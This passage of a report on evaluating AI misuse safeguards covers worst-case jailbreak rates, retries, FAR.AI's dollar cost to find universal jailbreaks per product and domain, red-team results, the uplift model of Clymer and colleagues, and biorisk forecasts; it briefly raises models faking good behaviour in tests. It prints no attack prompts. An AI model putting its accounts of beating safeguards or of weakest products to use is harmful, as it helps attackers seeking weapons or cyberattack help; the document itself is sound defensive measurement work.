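For access routes, the developer also has to consider how likely the attacker is to get in. Suppose a skilled group has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the weights in the worked example. Its chance of getting a given harmful answer that way is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so theft is the group's best route only if its chance of getting the answer through the developer's product is below 0.09. If the weights leak publicly, the chance of access becomes 1 and the maximum over routes rises to 0.90.

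The worst case should also account for special access programs. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a tier called Daybreak Red, which gives approved defenders models trained specifically for cybersecurity. If an attacker could pass the approval process, the worst case would have to include those models.

### When attackers rewrite their requests

So far, every test in the worked example has used the same 200 requests in the same wording. Suppose the developer gives a skilled red team the same 200 harmful goals and lets it reword the requests, study the product's responses and try again. The team gets usable answers for 60 of the 200, a rate of 0.30. That is more than six times the 0.045 from the fixed requests, and five times the developer's limit of 0.06.

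It is also above 0.135, the upper limit calculated earlier from the separate tests. That limit is based on how often the filters missed the requests in their original wording. Each of the team's 60 successes got past the filters, so their miss rate on the rewritten requests was at least 0.30.

The team's 60 successes can't be compared with the bare trained model's 36, because the team put in far more effort than the fixed test involved.

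The exact 95% interval for 60 successes on 200 goals is about 0.24 to 0.37. It accounts for chance in which goals the developer chose, but not for the team's skill. A better team might reach a success rate of 0.50.

A worst-case test therefore has to be both adaptive and end-to-end, but published tests often have only one of these features. In one jailbreak test from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), simulated attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, but they face the model without the full production safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests whole products, but with attacks that do not adapt to their responses. The omission matters because attacks designed for layered pipelines have beaten a safeguard stack that standard attacks could not.

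### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker with no skill can send the same request again. AI models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the deployed success rate of 0.045 per try, an attacker has a 0.37 probability of succeeding at least once in ten tries and 0.90 in fifty. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore do as well against the product as they would with a single try against the unguarded model.

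But the tries may not be independent. If the same nine requests always pass and the other 191 always fail, retrying doesn't help the attacker. In an intermediate case, 20 of the requests each pass 45% of the time and the rest never pass. A single round of testing would give about the same result in all three cases.

| How the 0.045 arises | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 4.5% chance on each try | 0.045 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
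| 20 requests each have a 45% chance, the rest none | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same nine requests always pass | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The developer can tell these cases apart by sending each request several times. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI sent 360 harmful requests ten times each without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Repetition alone therefore achieved little, even against the weakest of the four products. But some of the blocking was random, since the same request could be rejected before reaching the model on one run and get through on another.

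Skilled attackers do better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from public red-teaming competitions, gives success rates per attempt for 24 models in November 2026. They range from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 231 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and about 6 against the second.

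Attempts aren't independent. Gray Swan reports that across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made 1,260 independent attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill probably matter too. The average success rate per attempt therefore doesn't describe the typical participant or the best one.

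Account controls also limit retries. If the developer bans a user after five suspicious requests, fifty tries require ten accounts. In the independent case, at least one of five tries would succeed with probability 0.21, so a ban that attackers cannot evade would prevent most of the risk that retries add.

### What it costs to break a product

The *AI Security Leaderboard* expresses the worst case as how much money an attacker needs. FAR.AI tested the products in June and July 2026 with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. It tried 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

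To avoid the expense of running every candidate on every request, FAR.AI tested candidates in three stages. A candidate first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. The first stage discards few good candidates, because one with a true success rate of 75% would fail it only about 3% of the time.

FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak this way. The estimate multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates the attacker must try. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas.

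| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

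Grok's results show why the lowest cost is more informative than the average. If we count its biology result as $14,200, the mean cost over the five domains is about $2,960, which the leaderboard would rate as moderate. Yet an attacker could break each of the other four domains for about $200 or less. The right figure still depends on the attacker, since one willing to use any weapon would choose the cheapest domain, while one set on a biological weapon would face Grok's strongest safeguards.

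Which domain is weakest also depends on the formula used to calculate cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that Grok's weakest domain, which was cyber, was reachable for $24. This figure is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In the table, cyber is instead the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains. The adjustment for near-duplicates may explain the reversal, since finding many versions of one jailbreak can lower the average cost. By the same simpler calculation, the cost across all domains was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

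The estimate also depends on the attacker's strategy. When FAR.AI repeated it for an attacker who skips the cheap first screen and tests every candidate in full, Gemini's cyber figure rose from $581 to $6,200. That would move Gemini from the moderate band to the strong one, although its safeguards had not changed. The models' ranking stayed the same in every variation FAR.AI tried.

The $14,200 is a lower bound for domains in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. None of 1,000 random candidates worked, so the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, and the attacker would have to test several hundred candidates before finding one that works. This estimate applies only to jailbreaks built from the same techniques in the same way, and a different kind of attack could be much cheaper.

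### What the price leaves out

The cost estimate includes the fees for using the model, but not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. It also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The real cost would be higher for most people.

Other omissions make the products look safer than they are. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The headline costs also assume a random search. Among the random candidates, 6.3% were universal against Grok in at least one domain and 1.8% against Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of those the red-teamer chose. Expertise therefore made universal jailbreaks about 12 times as common for Grok and 26 times as common for Gemini.

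Neither set of candidates yielded a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But on August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had been used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI and contributed to the leaderboard. The article also mentions an alleged narrower cyber jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

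FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in AISI's test. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. Even so, the two results show that a search through a fixed pool can fall far short of what experts achieve.

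The leaderboard results are also several months old. Gray Swan's tracker has newer results for attacks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Against Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, because one successful attempt may not produce a jailbreak that works on most requests.

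### Objections to the worst case

A maximum can only rise as testers try more attacks. A developer that tests for a month will usually report a worse figure than one that tests for a day, even if its product is safer. If release depends only on the maximum, developers have an incentive to test less.

Part of the rise can be luck. Suppose 20 attack methods all have a true success rate of 0.045 on the product, and the developer tries each on 200 requests. The best-scoring method would typically succeed about 15 times, for a measured rate of 0.075. The developer can remove this error by running that method again on new requests, which is one reason FAR.AI used new ones in its second stage. The rest of the rise comes from finding attacks that really are better, and it would remain after a rerun.

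If attackers put in enough effort, the worst case may also look the same for every product. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule that fails any product with a universal jailbreak would have failed them all. But the same report shows that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier, an improvement that a pass/fail rule would ignore.

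The usual response is for the developer to estimate how often a specified threat actor would succeed with a fixed amount of skill, money and time, rather than ask whether anyone could break the product. More testing can still raise the estimate, but only until the testers have found the best attack that this actor could carry out.

This also keeps a developer's own resources from distorting the result. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that search would cost more than $700,000, over 20 times the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has less than $30,000. A jailbreak that only such a search can find is weak evidence of what the novice could do alone.

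On the other hand, $30,000 is more than twice the leaderboard's $14,200, so a product can get the best rating without any evidence that it would withstand everything the novice could afford. A developer who uses the leaderboard to support a claim about this actor would need a longer search, or evidence that the novice could not build comparable software.

Another option is to report the success rate at every level of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does this with risk-compute curves, which show the share of attacks that succeed within a given amount of computing power. The curve can be summarized by the computing power needed to reach a 50% success rate, or by the area under it, which is larger when attacks succeed early. In the worked example, with tries instead of computing power on the horizontal axis, the independent case reaches 50% at the sixteenth try and the case with nine fixed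 requests never does.

A curve lets the reader choose the budget, so a developer doesn't need to run a separate test for each threat actor. But the curve still depends on how effort is measured. AISI's comparison uses expert time, which the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on how long such attacks take, calls a "pretty rough metric". Computing power is easier to measure but leaves out human skill. Dollars depend on the price of the model, so if a company halved its prices, the leaderboard's cost to break its product would also halve.

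Jailbreaks can also spread, which weakens any argument that relies on the attacker's limited budget. If an expert posts one online, a novice with no money can copy it and may match the expert's success rate until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that many offer researchers no official way to report one. A novice's budget should therefore include jailbreaks already in circulation, and how quickly the developer fixes them is part of the product's protection.

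Attackers can switch products too. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that someone refused by one model will probably try several, so industry-wide safety depends on the weakest models within reach. For an attacker who needs help that any of the four products could give, the cost is Grok's $58, however strong the others are. This is a worst case over companies, and only the developer of the weakest product can improve it alone.

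Finally, a worst-case estimate doesn't reflect how common capable attackers are. Suppose that in the worked example, attackers as skilled as the red team have a success rate of 0.30 and everyone else has a rate of 0.045. The average over all attempts would exceed the limit of 0.06 only if more than about 6% of attempts came from the skilled group. If a developer reports only the 0.30, readers can't tell whether the product can be broken by a handful of experts or by anybody. The developer also needs some estimate of who will attack and how often.

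### Probabilities for intelligent attackers

Terrorism analysts have argued about such estimates for years. A common formula is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used versions of this formula to set priorities.

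Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the three numbers may be correlated and that intelligent attackers adapt their plans to what they learn. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, might look for the city with the weakest buildings. A fixed probability of attack doesn't account for the correlation or the adaptation.

Supporters of the formula replied that all probabilities, for terrorism as for natural hazards, depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answer with invented examples. In one, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always picks the third, so the attacks at the top of the list never happen. In another, the attacker picks whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed,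 so even a random ranking would come true. A public leaderboard of AI safeguards could have a similar effect by showing attackers which product to try first.

The attacker's knowledge matters even if the defender keeps the analysis secret. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no extra protection. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either one to 200,000.

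If the attacker knows no more than the defender, B is the obvious choice. Heavy protection for B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), and light protection for both saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection for B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection for both now saves

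0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The best defense changes even though the 30% and 60% stay the same. AI attackers are often in this position because they can test a jailbreak on a harmless request, or on their own copy of a similar model, before using it for something that might get them banned.

Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine a record of earlier attacks in which A succeeded far more often than B. The attackers know who carried out each attack, which the record leaves out.

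| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers mostly chose it. If the defender strengthens its protection against A, attackers will move to B and succeed about twice as often as before. An AI developer could make the same mistake by concentrating on the route with the highest success rate in its logs, when that rate is high only because the route attracts the most skilled users.

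Cox instead proposes a two-level model. For each defense it could adopt, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the defense that leaves the attacker with the worst options. This worst-case reasoning suits a developer deciding where to spend its next million dollars, because strengthening a filter does little good if the best attackers can easily switch to another route.

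Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probabilities but calculates them by modeling the attacker's decision, including the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs about what will work. The defender doesn't know these things, so the analyst assigns a probability to each possible kind of attacker and works out what each would do against a given defense. An attack's estimated probability is the combined probability of the attackers who would choose it. If the defense changes, the analyst repeats the calculation to update the probabilities.

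This method answers the objection to fixed probabilities, but the analyst still has to guess what attackers want and know, and how far they anticipate the defender's reasoning. For AI misuse, there is little data to check those guesses against. The method is probably most useful for comparing defenses, where the same error in the guesses affects every option.

Brown and Cox recommend a compromise when the defender cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The defender states a range of plausible ones and chooses the action that does best under the worst of them. In the worked example, suppose the developer is confident only that between 1% and 10% of harmful attempts come from people as skilled as its red team. The average success rate is then between 0.048 and 0.071. The high end exceeds the limit of 0.06, so a developer following this rule would not release the product yet. It could improve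 the safeguards, or look for evidence that skilled attackers make fewer than 6% of the attempts.

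## Turning a failure rate into an estimate of harm

So far, the worked example has used the developer's limit of 0.06 without explaining how to set it. To set such a limit, a developer has to know how much harm a given attack success rate leads to, which can't be determined from the rate alone. If the product receives 10,000 harmful requests a year and 4.5% succeed, attackers get 450 usable answers. The resulting harm depends on how many of those attackers are serious, how many answers an attack takes, how often it fails for other reasons, and whether the attacker could have carried it out without AI.

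The rate also doesn't measure how much the safeguards slow anyone down. If attempts are independent and take ten minutes each, a rate of 0.045 means an average delay of under four hours per answer, but if the safeguards always block the same requests, repeating those requests will never get an answer.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues use test results to estimate harm based on how much safeguards delay attackers. Safeguards usually delay a harmful answer rather than block it completely, and most attackers eventually give up. The uplift model estimates how many attacks succeed because the AI system exists, and how much the delay reduces that number. In this model, an attempt is a whole project lasting more than two weeks, not a single request.

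The inputs are:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from each success
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that actors are willing to spend
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the AI system
- p_unguarded(t), the same chance with the unguarded variant
- Q, the number of harmful requests per week that an actor would make to the unguarded variant
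- E(r), the total time an actor loses to evading safeguards over r requests

Threat experts estimate the first four. They use capability tests to estimate p_unguarded and Q, while E(r) comes from a red team's attacks on the safeguarded system. The unguarded and system-guarded results enter the calculation at different points, so the developer has no reason to average them or pick the larger. The calculation doesn't use the model-guarded result.

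The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral is the average chance of success over all the times that actors spend. The developer calculates R once with p_none and once with p_guarded, the curve for the safeguarded system. The difference is the added risk. The guarded curve comes from

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

With the unguarded model, r requests take r/Q weeks. Safeguards add E(r) weeks, so the actor takes that much longer to reach the same chance of success. If 20 requests take four weeks without safeguards and evasion adds eight, an actor facing the safeguards has the same chance of success after twelve weeks as an unguarded user has after four.

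### An invented case

Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year. Half of the attempts stop after 4 weeks, 40% after 12 weeks and 10% after 40 weeks. The safeguards triple the time any given number of requests takes, so the chance of success after 12 weeks with safeguards equals the chance after 4 weeks without them.

| Time spent | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
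|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 12 weeks | 40 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 40 weeks | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Each total is a sum over the three groups. Without AI, for example, it is 50 × 0.0001 + 40 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.095, or about one success every ten years. The unguarded model would add 0.95 − 0.095 = 0.855 successes a year, and the safeguarded one adds 0.16 − 0.095 = 0.065. The safeguards remove about 92% of the added risk. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the safeguards would cut the added harm from $855 million a year to $65 million.

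The ten most persistent actors account for 0.06 of the remaining 0.065. The 12-week group gains nothing from the AI system, because the delay cancels the help. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people would keep going for most of a year, which is probably the input experts know least about.

Equation 2 in Clymer and colleagues' paper, the formula for risk without AI, contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unguarded model instead of the curve for no AI, which the definitions require. As printed, it gives a risk without AI of 0.95 and an added risk of 0.16 − 0.95 = −0.79, which would mean that releasing the product prevents attacks.

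### Measuring the delay

To estimate E(r), the developer has a red team work through a set of harmful requests and records how many each member has fulfilled over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). The developer then combines the members' curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

E(r) includes bans as a time penalty, which a second team measures by testing the identity checks. Testing these checks separately gives the red team more time to search for jailbreaks. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the second team cannot use.

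Suppose 20 requests would take 40 hours without safeguards. A red teamer spends 50 hours evading the refusals and filters and would have been banned five times. If the second team needs six hours to set up each replacement account, the bans add 30 hours. The total is 40 + 50 + 30 = 120 hours, triple the original time, as in the invented case. Without bans it would be 90 hours. This assumes that every new account takes as long to set up as the first, but someone who has found a reliable way past the identity checks will probably need less time for the next one.

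The timing of the delay matters too. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes eight weeks and the safeguards cost the attacker nothing afterwards. An actor with 12 weeks still gets four useful weeks, as before. An actor with 40 weeks now gets 32 instead of about 13. If the unguarded chance of success after 32 weeks is 0.04, and the 4-week group simply works without AI, the expected successes are

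50 × 0.0001 + 40 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.445.

The added risk is then 0.35, over five times the earlier figure. Quick fixes and bans help prevent this by making attackers repeat the work of gaining access they already had.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also retrains them whenever a red teamer has fulfilled three requests. Otherwise, a red teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day.

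### If the safeguards suddenly fail

A developer can also use the model to estimate what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. Clymer and colleagues simulate many attempts with different starting dates and have all safeguards fail on a chosen day. Attempts that begin after that day follow the unguarded curve from the start. If an attempt is already under way, the simulation moves it to the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success as it had when the safeguards failed, and continues from there.

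In the invented case, an actor who has spent 12 weeks facing the safeguards is where an unguarded user would be after 4. If the safeguards fail that day and the actor continues for another 28 weeks, the final position is equivalent to 32 unguarded weeks. The chance of success is 0.04 instead of 0.011, but still below the 0.05 of someone who never faced safeguards. (The published pseudo-code adds the chance accumulated before the failure to a figure that already includes it, so it overstates the risk.)

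As old attempts end and new ones begin, the yearly total rises from 0.16 toward 0.95, the total without safeguards. A failure of the safeguards therefore can't raise it above 0.95. A developer that could tolerate 0.95 successes a year would not need safeguards to meet its limit.

Risk takes time to rise after a jailbreak because attempts to cause harm take time. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, three months pass between the jailbreak and the day the risk exceeds the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has time to fix the problem or restrict access. A one-month response would be too slow to stop a cyberattack that takes an afternoon, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

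The ceiling also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of an AI system that will help with anything could attract new attackers, and the total could then exceed 0.95.

### Which assumptions matter

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the model's assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is one of the hardest to defend. If access to the safeguarded system raised the number of attempts from 100 to 200, the expected number of successes would be 0.32 and the added risk would be 0.225, more than three times the original estimate. If access instead led ten of the 4-week actors to continue for 40 weeks, the added risk would be 0.173.

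*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows for this effect in its model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. In its main AI scenario, the share of people willing to try doubles for everyone except biology PhDs, because better odds make the attempt more attractive. Ability and willingness also multiply each other's effect. If science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If instead the share of them willing to try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

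The model also assumes that actors make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded system. A sensible attacker would skip the requests that trigger the filters and look up the answers elsewhere, or use the AI only for the steps where it saves the most time. Either tactic would make the real delay shorter than the measured one.

At the other extreme, very strong safeguards can make the formula give a negative added risk. If safeguards made an attack take ten times as long, the expected successes would be at most 0.028, below the 0.095 without AI. Some attackers might waste months on a system that refuses to help, but a cautious developer should assume that they would give up on it and work without AI. The chance of success with the safeguarded AI should then never be lower than the chance without AI.

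An average delay can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose one actor in ten finds a jailbreak at once and the other nine get no help at all. The expected number of successes is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.18, so the added risk is about 0.086. That is more than the 0.065 in the original case, even though the safeguards defeat 90% of actors completely. Clymer and colleagues make E(r) a random variable for this reason. A developer that replaces it with its mean loses the information about how attackers differ.

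The expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's probability of success, whether or not the attempts are independent, provided each probability is right. But depending on how attempts are correlated, an average of 0.16 successes a year could mean a 16% chance of one success or a 1.6% chance of ten, and a government would prepare for those very differently.

### From the estimate to a safety case

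A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim in Clymer and colleagues' example is that the added risk stays below a threshold T. Three claims support it: the AI system can push risk past T only by helping novices along one identified route to harm, the risk from that route stays below T while the safeguards and procedures remain in place, and the developer will keep them in place.

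The second of these needs the most evidence. The developer has to show that its test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that its red team is better than the novices it stands in for. Red teamers therefore earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and hold no shares in the company. They can start with the easiest requests, which real attackers often cannot do. The developer must also show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The example relies partly on a judgment that models in 2025 could not reliably fake good behavior, which a developer would have to revisit for current models.

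Testing continues after release because thousands of users may find what a small red team missed. If the estimate for the coming month approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a long argument like this needs very high confidence in every part. The example rests on eleven lowest-level claims. If a developer were 95% sure of each and the claims were independent, it could be only 57% sure that all eleven were true. If no two claims could be false together, the figure would be 45%. The evidence for many of the claims is simply "expert assessment", so it matters how good experts are at this kind of estimate.

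### What experts expect, and what a trial found

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts and skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median answers of the 46 experts.

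| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and other measures | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points, and the measures reduce this to 0.1, a cut of 89%. This is close to the 92% in the invented case. But the experts were judging a package that included safeguards against jailbreaks, a requirement that companies keep the weights of frontier models private, and a legal duty on DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders, so a developer can't attribute the whole reduction to its own filters.

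Most of the experts also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake on practical laboratory work, where they overestimated how many novices would succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which novices attempted three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of the 77 with access to AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists did worst, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without.

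Some of the models in the trial had their biological safeguards removed, so its result is close to a direct measurement of what the unguarded variant adds, though an imprecise one. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval excludes the tenfold improvement in the invented case, at least for those tasks and for models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

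Tests done on a computer give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with little biology training perform at or above expert level. A developer that used such scores as the success curve for a real attack would assume that laboratory work adds no difficulty.

Even a real gain in laboratory skill may not raise risk proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold gain roughly doubled the median forecast of a major outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. When the imagined success rate with AI was 50%, a tenfold gain, the forecast was 1.3%, about four times the original. Part of the reason may be that these forecasts include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what novices can achieve.

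After seeing the real results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Analysts can also check the inputs against history. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. A model that predicts 0.095 successful attacks a year without AI predicts nearly five in fifty years. If none had happened in that time, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be under 1%.

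### Models with more steps

Righetti divides the route to harm into more parts. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people in each group, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. His main scenario assumes that AI raises science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% and helps them plan an attack, which raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. These figures assume no safeguards, so in the uplift model they would belong with the unguarded curve.

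The research group SaferAI has built nine such models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, it divides an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, which follows the chain rule and avoids treating the steps as independent.

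Experts link these quantities to AI by answering questions such as "if an AI system could solve this test problem, how likely would this step be to succeed?" AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, but none of the four quantities consistently drove the increase. The uplift model would leave out part of that increase, because in that model AI affects only how long an attempt takes.

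SaferAI's models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so the models leave out the effect of safeguards. A developer could add this effect by measuring the delay that safeguards cause, as Clymer and colleagues do, but would have to measure it for every step that the AI helps with.

The estimates are still rough. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine models, and an AI model playing five different experts supplied them for the others. Where SaferAI could compare the two, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the project says that relying on only two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the main limitation. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

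### Ranges and safety margins

All these methods depend on uncertain inputs, and multiplying those inputs together increases the uncertainty. In the survey that accompanied Righetti's model, the typical 90% range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

A developer can work out such a range for the invented case. The best estimate of 0.065 added successes is 100 attempts multiplied by an added chance of 0.00065 per attempt. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that they have the number of attempts right to within a factor of 3 and the added chance to within a factor of 5. Multiplying the two factors would give 15, but that treats both estimates as badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a scale of ratios, the combined factor is

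exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 5)²)) = 7.0.

The 90% range therefore runs from 0.065 / 7.0 = 0.009 to 0.065 × 7.0 = 0.46. With more inputs or less regular distributions, the developer would use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

Like safeguard failures, errors in estimates can be dependent. An expert who overestimates how many people want to attack may also overestimate how capable they are. If the two errors always went together, the factor would be 15 and the top of the range 0.98. SaferAI's simulations partly allow for this by taking all the inputs in each run from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together.

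The range also changes the expected value, or mean. High values pull the mean up more than low values pull it down, so the mean here is 0.13, twice the best estimate. A developer that uses only the best estimate will therefore usually underestimate expected harm. The width and symmetry of the ranges can also affect comparisons with a baseline. In two of SaferAI's models, current AI appeared to reduce risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the baseline had, which lowered the mean.

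Suppose the developer can accept 0.2 added successes a year. This is a limit on harm, unlike the 0.06 limit on the attack success rate. The decision then depends on which figure the developer compares with the 0.2 limit.

| Standard | Figure to compare with 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate below the limit | 0.065 | Pass |
| Expected value below the limit | 0.13 | Pass |
| 95% confidence that the true value is below the limit | 0.46 | Fail |

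Clymer and colleagues' top claim concerns expected harm, so the second standard matches it. But under that standard, there is still about a 17% chance that the true figure exceeds 0.2. To keep this chance to 5% or less, a developer needs a safety margin of 7, so its best estimate can be no higher than 0.2 / 7.0 = 0.028.

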